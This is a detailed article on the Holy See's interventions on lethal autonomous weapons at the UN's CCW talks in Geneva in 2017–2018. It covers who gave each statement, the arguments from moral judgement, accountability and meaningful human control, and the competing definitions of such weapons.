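# Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič's statements on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, 2017–2018

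## The speaker, the forum and the three sessions

In November 2017 states opened their first formal talks at the United Nations in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The term refers to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, though states have never agreed on an exact definition. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, took part as a state does. Its delegation spoke four times over three sessions, in November 2017, April 2018 and August 2018. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič headed the Holy See's Geneva mission throughout this period, and the Catholic press attributed one of the four statements to him and quoted it at length.

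Jurkovič, born in Kočevje, Slovenia, in 1952, entered the Holy See's diplomatic service in 1984 and took a doctorate in canon law, the Church's legal system, in 1988. He became nuncio, the pope's ambassador, to Belarus in 2001, then to Ukraine, and to Russia and Uzbekistan in 2011. Pope Francis appointed him Permanent Observer to the UN in Geneva in February 2016 and in June 2021 moved him to Canada, where he is still nuncio in 2026. He gave his first speech on autonomous weapons within two months of his appointment to Geneva. The position he defended there, and much of its wording, predated his appointment.

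### A full party to the treaty

Despite the title "Permanent Observer", the Holy See formally took part in the talks on LAWS on the same footing as Russia or the United States. It has "international juridical personality as a sovereign state" (Landry, *The Work of the Holy See at the United Nations*, 2018), and it signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors. At the UN itself it has chosen to remain an observer, which can speak in the General Assembly but not vote. The LAWS talks, however, take place under a separate treaty with its own membership, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the Holy See is a full party to it. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists it among the "High Contracting Parties", the formal name for states bound by the treaty, while Egypt appears only as a signatory and Iran and Ghana as observers.

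The CCW is a 1980 framework convention to which states attach separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Catholic Review mentions those on land mines, blinding lasers and incendiary devices. The protocol on blinding lasers matters most for LAWS because states adopted it in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have cited it as a precedent.

Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so in practice a single country can block a proposal that every other country accepts (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular for using the rule this way, but nobody disputes the rule itself. Under this rule the Holy See could have withheld its consent from a report, which an observer could not do, but it had no means of getting a ban past one determined opponent.

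### From informal meetings to formal talks

The CCW's parties first agreed to discuss LAWS in 2013. Informal meetings of experts, which had no power to negotiate, followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016.

Jurkovič's predecessor in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, set out the Holy See's early position. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) addressed both kinds of weapon at the CCW's annual meeting on 14 November 2013. At the first informal meeting, on 13 May 2014, he asked whether well-programmed machines could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death" and answered no. The full text, in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), urges states to act before the technology spreads, as they had with blinding lasers, but does not contain the word "ban". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition of non-governmental organisations,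 nonetheless counted the Holy See among five states that explicitly called for a ban at that meeting, with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. The delegation may have gone further in another intervention that week, or the campaigners may have taken the comparison with blinding lasers as a call for a ban, which would be a fair reading. In November 2014, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See tells UN*, Tomasi asked for an approach wider than the purely military one. In his first speech on the subject, on 11 April 2016, Jurkovič explicitly asked the CCW for a "courageous decision of prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons". In a speech to the CCW on 12 December 2016, printed in full by Vatican Radio (2016), he complained more broadly that military logic had driven most rapid advances in science and technology.

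That December speech was delivered at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, which ended the informal phase and created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Digital Watch's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) summarises the group's mandate as examining emerging technologies in the area of LAWS in light of the convention's purposes. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of state delegations, with outside experts invited to speak on panels. It adopts its report by consensus and passes it to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, which decides whether the work continues. Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018.

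The first session was delayed because states had not paid their dues. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of that session, the CCW's president, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, postponed the opening meeting from April 2017 to August and then cancelled it. Brazil owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. It paid later in the year, and the group met from 13 to 17 November with 86 countries attending. Brazil called for a ban for the first time at that session.

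The group met for ten days in 2018, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. After a general exchange of views, it worked through four agenda items: how to characterise the weapons, what part humans should play in the use of lethal force, possible military applications, and options for dealing with the risks. At the end of the August session, the group agreed on a report that set out ten "possible guiding principles".

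### The four interventions

| Date | Debate | Speaker | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2017 | General exchange of views | Unnamed delegate | UN recording log, speaker list, one line in a campaign report |
| 9 April 2018 | General exchange of views | Jurkovič | Long press quotations, speaker list, official report |
| 27 August 2018 | Characterisation of the weapons | Unnamed delegate | Speaker list |
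| 31 August 2018 | Revised draft of the group's report | Unnamed delegate | Speaker list |

On 13 November 2017 the Holy See spoke between India and Spain. The UN's recording log, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), shows that its turn began at 11:25 and lasted five minutes and 49 seconds. The UN holds the audio, which it treats as the official record, but the log lists speakers by state, without personal names. *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, gives only "Holy See (Mr.)". Quotations from that morning therefore cannot safely be attributed to Jurkovič. On the content of the speech, Wareham reports only that the Holy See repeated its call for a prohibition, as did Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba,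 Pakistan and Panama. The campaign had an obvious interest in a long list of supporters, but Wareham worked from posted statements and notes taken in the room, and the report matches what Jurkovič had asked for in 2016.

The speech of 9 April 2018 is the best documented. Jurkovič argued that LAWS would make war less humane and leave no one accountable, because no machine can make the judgements that the use of force demands. Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) names him as the speaker, gives the date and quotes him at length. The Catholic Register's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) carries the same story, dated 12 April, so the two count as one source. The official report provides independent support by listing the Holy See among the delegations that took part in the general exchange that day.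 The speech is known only through the press quotations, which cover most of an argument, but Jurkovič may have made points that the reporter left out.

The August session is even less well documented. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists "Holy See (Mr.)" as speaking on 27 August, between Spain and Finland, in the debate on characterisation. It lists "Holy Sea (Mr.)" as speaking on the revised draft report on 31 August, after China and before Costa Rica. No text of either intervention has been found. The official report doesn't show what the Holy See said, because the chair's summary of the debates attributes views to "some delegations" or "many delegations" without naming them.

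The label "Mr." does not show whether Jurkovič gave all four statements, because Reaching Critical Will also uses it for 9 April, when the speaker was an archbishop. At least two other men at the mission, Fr. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, worked on the subject. Heads of mission tend to deliver the opening statement and leave detailed drafting sessions to their staff, so Jurkovič is a likelier speaker for November than for August, but that is a guess from diplomatic habit. The statements of 13 November, 27 August and 31 August are therefore best attributed to the delegation.

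The Holy See is also missing from the speaker lists for the 2018 debates on the human role in the use of force and on options, where states argued over a treaty, and for the November 2017 debate on the way ahead. The human role and a treaty were its two main themes, but it seems to have made its case on them in general statements and left the exchanges that followed to others. Dominique Lambert, a University of Namur professor sympathetic to its position, spoke as an invited expert on 14 November 2017 and again on 12 April 2018. He had written the main studies in a volume on robotic weapons that the mission's staff introduced, but he spoke as a panellist, and his remarks do not count as statements of the Holy See.

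### Whose words they were

*The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, was published by the Caritas in Veritate Foundation in November 2017, the month of the first session. It reprints the Holy See's main texts on LAWS from 2014 to 2016 and opens with an editorial signed by Abi Ghanem and Saldi. Much of what the press quoted from Jurkovič's April 2018 speech had already appeared in that editorial. The editorial calls the idea of a moral war fought by machines "a lure that conceals desperation"; the speech calls it "a lure for dominance that conceals desperation". Both recommend "a culture of dialogue and cooperation, not through an arms race". The editorial also warns of a world that leaves life-and-death questions to autonomous "machines"; the speech changes the word to "systems" and keeps most of the rest of the sentence.

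Other passages are older. In a paper of 16 April 2015, the mission argued that judging whether a military action is lawful is "too subtle to be entrusted to a machine". It gave the example of the principle of double effect, which permits an act with a foreseen but unintended bad effect under certain conditions. Jurkovič used the same example in 2018 and changed "subtle" to "nuanced". The remark that moral reasoning is more than a "collection of algorithms" comes from Tomasi's speech of May 2014. The charge that these weapons bring "a total lack of accountability" comes from Jurkovič's speech of April 2016.

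The mission's staff most likely drafted the speech from the mission's files. The April text therefore reveals little about Jurkovič's personal theology of war, but it is better evidence of what the Holy See thought, because an ambassador, two working papers and an editorial had already made the same claims. The missing names also matter less, since whoever spoke in August probably drew on the same arguments, although that doesn't justify attributing particular sentences to Jurkovič.

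Because these statements reuse so many phrases, a quotation's wording doesn't reliably identify the meeting it came from. Even "November 2017" is ambiguous, because the CCW's parties held their annual meeting from 22 to 24 November, the week after the GGE, and Wareham lists the Holy See among the speakers in that meeting's general debate as well. Jurkovič addressed the CCW again on 22 November 2018. Catholic World Report's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) records that he called for "a responsible attitude of prevention", similar to the "reasonable attitude of prevention" Tomasi had asked for in 2014. Jurkovič also spoke to the GGE on 26 March 2019, when, according to CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019), he asked how such weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

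## Why a human must decide on lethal force

In his speech of 9 April 2018, as quoted by Crux, Jurkovič made three arguments, which concerned judgement, responsibility and the effect of machine warfare on those who wage it. At the first session, on 13 November 2017, the delegate urged states to "place ethics above technology", according to *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017), a daily report from the talks. He also argued that legal decisions often require people to interpret a rule to preserve its spirit, which machines can never do.

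### Judgement and algorithms

Jurkovič developed the same argument in April, saying that anyone who uses armed force must check at all times that it is legitimate, lawful and in keeping with its purpose. This requires understanding the situation and working out which rule applies and how. He said such understanding goes "well beyond the potentialities of algorithms", so a machine cannot do the checking and should not be entrusted with the decision to use force.

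The mission had defended the middle step in its April 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. It drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who held that prudence is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases and comes with experience. The mission gave the example of a judge, who must interpret vague terms, fill gaps in the law and settle conflicts between norms. A judge must sometimes break the letter of a rule to save its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to transgress its own rules. In 2016 it applied this argument to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The mission argued that even a machine that could tell combatants from civilians would fail here, because nobody can quantify the concepts involved. In an analysis of the early sessions, Lawfare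 called judging proportionality "a formidable challenge" for autonomous weapons, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

Jurkovič took the example of double effect from the 2015 paper. The principle goes back to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and its usual version has four conditions. It applies, for example, when a commander wants to bomb an arms depot and expects the blast to kill a family in the house beside it.

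1. The act must be permissible in itself. Destroying enemy munitions is, if the war is just.
2. The commander must intend only the good effect. A commander who wants the rockets gone, and would be relieved to see the family leave first, meets this condition. One who could wait an hour for the house to empty, at no cost, and doesn't bother has a doubtful claim to meet it.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The family's deaths do nothing to destroy the rockets. If the commander bombed the house to terrify the depot's guards into fleeing, the strike would fail this condition even with the same number of dead.
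4. The reason for acting must be grave enough to outweigh the harm. Rockets that the enemy will fire at a town tonight might be. A store of obsolete shells would not.

Software can estimate the blast, count the people in the house and wait for them to leave. It can therefore do much of what the fourth condition requires, although someone still has to decide how many deaths would be justified by destroying a given stock of rockets. The second and third conditions concern someone's reasons for acting. The mission argued in 2015 that intention doesn't easily correspond to anything in a robot.

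A bomb has no intentions either, but this doesn't make bombing impermissible, because the commander's intentions are enough. They are enough only because the commander chose this depot and knew about this house. If the commander releases a weapon that finds the depot by itself three hours later, nobody has formed any intention about the family or weighed their lives against the rockets. Double effect therefore supports having a human decide on each attack, and gives little reason to object to software that helps the commander decide.

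It also depends on a contested view of ethics. Philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon deny that an agent's intention determines whether an act is permissible, and the legal rule of proportionality concerns expected harm and expected advantage, not motive. A state that agrees with them can drop the second and third conditions, leaving the one easiest to reduce to a calculation.

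The United States challenged this whole argument in a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, written for the April session. It argued that autonomous functions can save civilians because munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves and automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately. Delegations discussed two examples that week, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). One was an existing system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds faster than any human could, with an operator who can intervene. The other was an underwater vessel, still in development, that compares its sonar readings with a ship registry and withholds or diverts its torpedoes if the ship is civilian.

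Neither case is much like the depot. An incoming shell is never a civilian, and no registry lists who is asleep in a house. The mission had pointed out in 2015 that wars now take place mainly in cities, where targets are rarely so easy to classify. This reply narrows the American argument but doesn't refute it. If software proved better than people at sparing civilians in a city, more civilians would die under a rule that a human must always decide, and the rule's defenders would need another justification for it.

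### A missing skill and a missing moral agent

Jurkovič combined two Holy See arguments for requiring a human decision when he said that weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". This can mean that machines are bad at a task, or that they cannot be responsible for killing someone, however well they perform.

Progress in AI can test the claim about performance. Acheson reports that Gary Marcus of New York University told the November 2017 session that AI systems could not yet deal with anomalous situations or common sense. That was true of systems at the time, but current models interpret legal texts and unfamiliar situations without a hand-written rule for each, so the mission's picture of a program mechanically applying norms is outdated. The mission did foresee machines that rewrite their own code, and answered in 2016 that they would still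 be following rules. This answer seems weak, because neurons follow the laws of physics and people are still capable of flexible judgement. Whether a given system can judge proportionality in a crowded street has to be tested, and the answer may change.

The claim about agency does not depend on how well the weapons perform. Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex told the same session that robots "are not moral beings" and that responsibility for what they do always lies with a person or a human institution. Tomasi had made the point in 2014 by imagining an "ethical governor", software that keeps a weapon within the laws of war. Even if it worked, he said, the lack of human involvement in the killing would remain. Since 2018 the Holy See has stated this claim more directly. WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons* quotes Archbishop Ettore Balestrero,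 who now holds Jurkovič's old post, as saying in 2024 that such weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities". The US bishops' conference, the USCCB, quotes Pope Leo XIV as saying, "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation, for it involves conscience".

The objection that a weapon is not a moral agent depends on a further premise, that every deliberate killing requires a person who has judged that killing to be justified. Most people would grant that weapons are not moral agents, but this alone forbids nothing, since it is equally true of landmines and artillery shells. The Holy See accepts the premise because it thinks the victim's dignity requires it. A government that judges weapons only by how many people they kill has no reason to accept it, and data on the weapons' accuracy will not settle the disagreement. The Holy See's view also has support outside the churches.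 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the 2017 session that compliance with humanitarian law would not be enough even if engineers achieved it.

### Who answers for the strike

Second, Jurkovič argued that automation blurs or erases the "traceability of the use of force". He said that once nobody can identify those responsible, violations of the law go unanswered, which "could progressively incite to war".

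In earlier papers, the mission argued that people hold a person responsible when a weapon under that person's control kills civilians, but that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon can blame a software bug, a design fault or a jammed signal. It noted in 2015 that lawyers in civilian cases already use technology to deflect blame in this way. In 2016 it added that authorities who know they'll have an excuse may take less care to avoid killing civilians.

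European governments answered that the law already deals with this. In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU told the November 2017 session that states and individuals who deploy any weapon "maintain the responsibility, if the law is breached". Spain placed responsibility on the operator and on whoever ordered the weapon's use, and Bulgaria thought such a rule would make states more careful when they review new weapons. In August 2018 the whole group agreed that humans must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a principle quoted in Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN* (2019).

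Even if everyone agrees that somebody must be responsible, a court may be unable to convict anyone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this difficulty in 2007. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and an operator who could not have foreseen what the machine would do may have had neither. Commanders can be liable for crimes they failed to prevent, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. A speaker at an April 2018 side event argued that humanitarian law applies to people and that machines are not legal agents, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*. The state remains liable and may have to pay compensation, but that doesn't hold any individual responsible for the deaths.

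Even so, "a total lack of accountability" is an overstatement, as the mission's own 2015 paper shows. In it, the mission accepted that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the machine into action, and quoted a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. It objected that the authority could always deny responsibility, but that is a problem of proof, which engineers can reduce. In April 2018, delegations asked for weapons whose actions people can record, audit and explain, and a good log may be better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory. However, a log won't help assign responsibility if it shows that everyone involved behaved reasonably and the weapon still destroyed a school.

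Jurkovič's further claim, that impunity would make war more likely, has less support. Tomasi had given a more plausible reason for this concern in 2014, that a government risks less politically by fighting if it loses no soldiers. Brazil and Pakistan raised a similar worry in November 2017. But the same reasoning applies equally to body armour and cruise missiles, and Tomasi himself called it legitimate to reduce the risk to one's own forces. None of these speakers offered evidence of how much autonomous weapons in particular would change a government's willingness to fight.

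### What machine warfare does to those who wage it

The third argument is the least precise. Jurkovič warned that LAWS would make war "even more inhumane" and call into question "the humanity of our societies". His concern went beyond the number of victims, since he traced the wish for such weapons to a "lack of confidence in the human person".

In its 2015 paper, the mission followed the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas in holding that people acquire a conscience by meeting others face to face. A soldier on the ground can see that someone is suffering, and may hold fire, help or negotiate. The mission compared armed machines to psychopaths because both are insensitive to such signs. It rejected the suggestion that engineers could program empathy, arguing that detecting distress in a face is different from sharing it. It also worried that political leaders, dazzled by fast and capable machines,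 might reach a point where "the decider decides not to decide anymore".

Soldiers commit massacres partly because of emotion. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who devised the "ethical governor", has long argued that robots could behave better than people in battle because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and need not shoot first to protect themselves. The Holy See's mission replied to this objection that a well-trained officer who is "sensitive to human values" can reduce the barbarity of war.

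That is true of good officers, but Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. Removing emotion removes both mercy and rage, and the mission didn't try to answer the empirical question of which loss matters more. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the April session that compassion and empathy are "key checks on the killing of civilians". Perhaps the best argument for this is that soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a crowd, and a government that fears such a refusal would find obedient machines useful. Russell similarly warned in 2017 that a state's autonomous weapons could be turned against its own population.

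The argument from the face has another difficulty, because bomber crews and gunners rarely see the people they kill. If distance corrupts, much of modern warfare was already corrupting before anyone built an autonomous weapon. The mission could reply that machines make the problem worse, which is plausible, but a difference of degree doesn't by itself establish the point at which a weapon becomes unacceptable.

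Some states made the moral objection a legal one by citing the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Under the clause, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in war where no treaty covers the case. Costa Rica argued in November 2017 that LAWS would violate it, while Brazil suggested using it to connect the rival approaches. Jurkovič used its wording in March 2019. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon on its own or is only a reminder that customary law still applies, so it is a weak basis for a ban without a treaty.

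### Meaningful human control

By 2018 most delegations agreed that humans should keep some kind of control, and many called this "meaningful human control". It means that a person must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for the decision to be truly theirs. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. In an April statement, Article 36 (2018) asked for reliable and predictable technology, and for a commander who understands the likely time and place of any force well enough "to make legal assessments and moral judgments".

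The Holy See asked for more. Tomasi called for "meaningful human intervention" in 2014, and in April 2015, in a speech published by Vatican Radio (2015), he proposed prohibiting lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control. The mission's working paper of 2016 set three conditions under which control of a partly autonomous robot would be real:

- a human supervisor can switch off the autonomous mode at any time;
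- the robot works in a bounded area, and its users know which people and objects are there and what events are likely;
- its users know all the ways it could behave.

Few battlefields meet the second condition, and a weapon that learns in use fails the third. A system that defends a closed base against incoming rockets might meet the conditions. Crux's quotations from April 2018 don't include the phrase "meaningful human control", but the Holy See has since adopted it. On 22 May 2025, it called such control "not only a matter of legal accountability, but also a moral responsibility" (Holy See, 2025).

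The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. "Appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the mission, and leaves the state using the weapon to set that level. "Meaningful human control" implies a minimum, though there is no agreement on what it is. "Control" also suggests that a commander still has power over the weapon after launch, whereas a commander can exercise judgement solely by deciding beforehand where and why to send it. The chair's list of candidate wordings in April 2018 contained six qualifiers and eight nouns, which delegations could combine to express almost any position.

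The American wording is sometimes the stronger one. In a paper on human-machine interaction for the August 2018 session, the United States observed that operators could have full control of a weapon but exercise almost no judgement if they pressed a button by reflex to approve each strike the machine recommended.

Something close to this may have happened in Gaza, where armies were already using the "killer robots" that the Holy See wants to ban, according to the Catholic Herald (2025). The best-known evidence is about a system that proposed targets but did not fire by itself. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was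 male, although the officers understood that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently under international law.

If the officers were right, the approvals fail every test above. Nobody can learn in 20 seconds who else is in the house, which an analyst must know to apply the fourth condition of double effect. The commander in Article 36's test would not understand enough to make a legal assessment. The approvals also fail the American standard. If the military's account is correct, people made the decisions and the software only sorted files. Outsiders can't tell which account is true without records of how long each review took and what the analyst saw.

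The two phrases lead to different conclusions when a commander studies an area carefully and then launches a weapon that will choose its own target there while out of contact. An American official could say that the commander had exercised appropriate judgement, but under the mission's 2016 conditions the commander would have lost control at launch.

The rules that states are negotiating in Geneva might also not cover the Gaza case. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A 20-second approval is arguably an intervention, so a system like Lavender could fall outside the rules however little its operators knew. Pope Leo's wording is broader. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence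 in War* (2026), he wrote that nobody may delegate lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes", and that control over them must be "effective, self-aware and responsible". An operator who approves a name without knowing why the machine chose it would not meet that standard.

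## What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

A treaty's definition would decide whether its rules apply to a system like Lavender, and states have argued about definitions since the talks began. A wide definition covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades and will not give up, while a narrow one may cover nothing that anyone has built or plans to build. A government that wants no treaty can also prevent negotiations by insisting that states first agree on a definition and then refusing to accept one.

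Three weapons are useful tests of the definitions. A pressure-operated landmine explodes when someone steps on it, perhaps years after it was laid. A ship's missile-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, tracks incoming missiles by radar. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it fires without waiting for an order, though the crew can still stop it. A loitering munition such as Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it and explodes without anyone approving that particular target.

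### Wide and narrow definitions

One of the widest definitions, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning it can select and attack targets without human intervention. In the wording printed in The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, selecting includes searching, detecting and tracking, and attacking includes damaging a target as well as destroying it. The article calls the landmine the first such weapon. Catholic Focus' *Fully automated and autonomous lethal weapons systems must be banned now* attributes the definition to the Red Cross, though a reader could mistake it for Jurkovič's because it appeared in a report of his speech of 22 November 2018.

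All three weapons fit this definition. The Red Cross did not propose to ban everything the definition covers, and wanted states to learn from existing weapons what kind of control is adequate. According to Surber (2018), in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, Red Cross lawyer Knut Dörmann explained the concern on 27 August 2018. He argued that if a machine can start an attack by itself, its users cannot be sure where, when or how it will attack. An American officer on the same panel replied that armies want such weapons precisely because they can adapt to uncertain surroundings.

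The Netherlands proposed a narrower definition in a working paper for the November 2017 session. It covers weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy them knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The last condition excludes the ship's gun. A Harpy that nobody can recall meets the definition, but a manufacturer could exclude it by adding an abort button, even if no operator ever had time to press it.

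China's position paper for April 2018 gave an even narrower definition, with five characteristics: lethality, no human intervention at any stage, no way of stopping the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. None of the three weapons has all five. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would prohibit nothing that is lawful now. Surber lists China among the states demanding a binding instrument in August 2018, but notes that it meant "fully" autonomous weapons. Under the position paper's definition, such an instrument would have required China to give up very little.

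Other governments excluded whole categories of weapon. Russia's paper for April 2018 left out ordnance, which arguably excludes mines and loitering munitions. The EU excluded automated and remotely operated systems in a statement of 27 August 2018 on the EEAS website. Remote control is easy to recognise, but there was no agreed line between automation and autonomy. In April, delegates had asked whether a highly automated cruise missile might one day count as autonomous.

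### The Holy See's own wording

In its working paper of 7 April 2016, written before the formal talks began and reprinted by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, the Holy See's mission defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting and triggering action on a target without human supervision". It compared such weapons by supervision, predictability and environment, and based its three conditions for real control on these features. A weapon counts even if it is unsupervised only some of the time, so the definition includes one with an autonomous mode that someone can switch off.

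The mission worried about unpredictability even in machines that were not weapons. It gave the example of a repair robot in a nuclear power station. The site has a clear boundary, but a robot that can reprogram itself might do anything inside it.

A year earlier, the mission had wanted to prohibit "the conjunction of potential lethality with a possible loss of effective control", and had explained that it was not targeting autonomy as such. That rule could also apply to simple automatic weapons. In their 2017 editorial, Abi Ghanem and Saldi suggest considering a ban on research into a much smaller class, "innovative" armed robots, whose programming, piloting and learning are all unsupervised. The term comes from Lambert's study in the same volume, which classifies robots as controlled, supervised, autonomous or innovative.

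Lambert also assumed that a physical robot can be recovered after it acts, so he excluded cruise missiles. Taken literally, this also excludes the Harpy, which blows up with its target. The mission's 2016 definition does not require such an exception, and a treaty that included it would miss one of the clearest cases of a machine choosing what to attack.

Here is how the definitions apply to the three weapons, including the one in the GGE's negotiating text of December 2025.

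| Definition | Landmine | Ship's missile-defence gun | Loitering munition that picks its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Probably | No, the crew can stop it | Yes, unless someone can abort the attack |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No |
| Holy See mission, 2015 | Probably | No, while the crew can stop it | Yes, if nobody can recall it |
| Holy See mission, 2016 | Doubtful | No, while the crew supervises it | Yes, if nobody supervises it |
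| Mission editorial, 2017 | No | No | Only if it learns or reprograms itself |
| GGE text, December 2025 | Doubtful | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes |

Landmines may not qualify under two of these definitions, because both require the weapon to "identify" a target. A mine reacts to weight and cannot tell a soldier from a child. The question matters little for anti-personnel mines, which most states have already banned under a separate 1997 treaty.

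The ship's gun is harder to classify. Mauri, in his legal study *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reads the 2016 paper as also covering supervised weapons that act too fast for anyone to react. On that reading the gun is a LAWS, because two seconds to object is too little time for a sailor to supervise it properly. Mauri then limits his analysis to attacks on people, since he takes the Holy See's main concern to be the encounter between one person and another. The 2016 definition has no such limit but needs one, because the mission's argument about seeing another person's face gives no reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles.

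### Four approaches and the August intervention

In April 2018 the chair tried to get around the competing definitions. His summary for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts sets out four ways of describing the weapons:

- The separative approach removes characteristics that have nothing to do with the convention's purposes and keeps those that clearly do.
- The cumulative approach puts every proposed characteristic on a master list, then tests each against technical, humanitarian or security criteria.
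- The accountability approach looks at which decisions people hand over to a machine, in what setting, and whether states and individuals remain answerable. It avoids ranking weapons by level of autonomy.
- The purpose-oriented and effect-based approach starts from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

A definition that requires a weapon to have every characteristic on a long list can be as empty as China's. In April, delegations pointed out another weakness of technical lists: a machine can be highly autonomous in navigation but have no autonomy in attack, while a "semi-autonomous" weapon can choose its targets alone. Starting from a weapon's effects avoids this problem, but a state that sees nothing wrong with those effects will say that the method assumes its conclusion.

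The 2008 ban on cluster munitions set a precedent for starting from effects. The states that agreed to it settled the definition during the negotiations, largely by asking which munitions had unacceptable effects on civilians. The Holy See belonged to the small group that led that process. In April 2018, some delegations similarly wanted policy to determine definitions, while others thought the group did not yet understand the technology well enough. *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the same split over whether a working definition had to come first.

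A defence ministry reasonably wants to know which of its programmes a treaty would end, but the demand for clarity also suited governments that opposed new rules. According to Surber, the states that wanted to continue talking in August included Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States, and some of this group cited the lack of a common understanding of LAWS or of human control. Russia insisted on its own definition. The April summary had suggested leaving lethality, the stop button, self-learning and whether LAWS already exist for later. That kept the talks moving, but the scope of a treaty depended on those questions.

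The Holy See said little about definitions at the first two sessions. On 13 November 2017, in a passage that Mauri quotes, its delegate objected to the "disappearance or concealment of the human agent" and warned against giving a robot an "electronic personality". He also raised the unpredictability of self-learning weapons. Mauri attributes the speech to Jurkovič, but the speaker lists do not confirm this. The known quotations from Jurkovič's speech of 9 April 2018 contain no definition, and the Holy See does not appear among the speakers in that week's debate on characterisation.

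The Holy See's delegation spoke in the debate on characterisation on 27 August. Mauri quotes a passage from the August session in which the delegation proposed "ethical implications" as the "starting point for a common understanding of LAWS" and called the Martens Clause, which the CCW repeats in its preamble, "a crucial regulating compass for our work". The passage most likely comes from 27 August, because the phrase "common understanding" is also in the title of the agenda item on characterisation. However, Mauri dates it only to the session, and the delegation spoke again on 31 August.

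In these sentences the delegation offered no definition and named no technical feature. It also did not say whether states needed a definition before negotiating. It probably thought they did not, because Surber counts the Holy See among the states demanding a legally binding instrument that same week, when no agreed definition existed. Austria took a similar line on 27 August. Its ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, wanted the group to concentrate on human control and leave aside the technicalities of autonomy, according to *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018).

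An advantage of starting from ethics is that, if the wrong lies in letting a machine decide to kill someone, the definition must cover every weapon that does so, however simple its software. But a naval officer cannot use the Martens Clause to judge whether two seconds and a stop button are enough. The mission's 2016 paper was more useful on this question, because an engineer can check whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and whether its users know the area. The quoted passage does not refer to that paper.

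### Can anyone control a weapon defined as uncontrolled?

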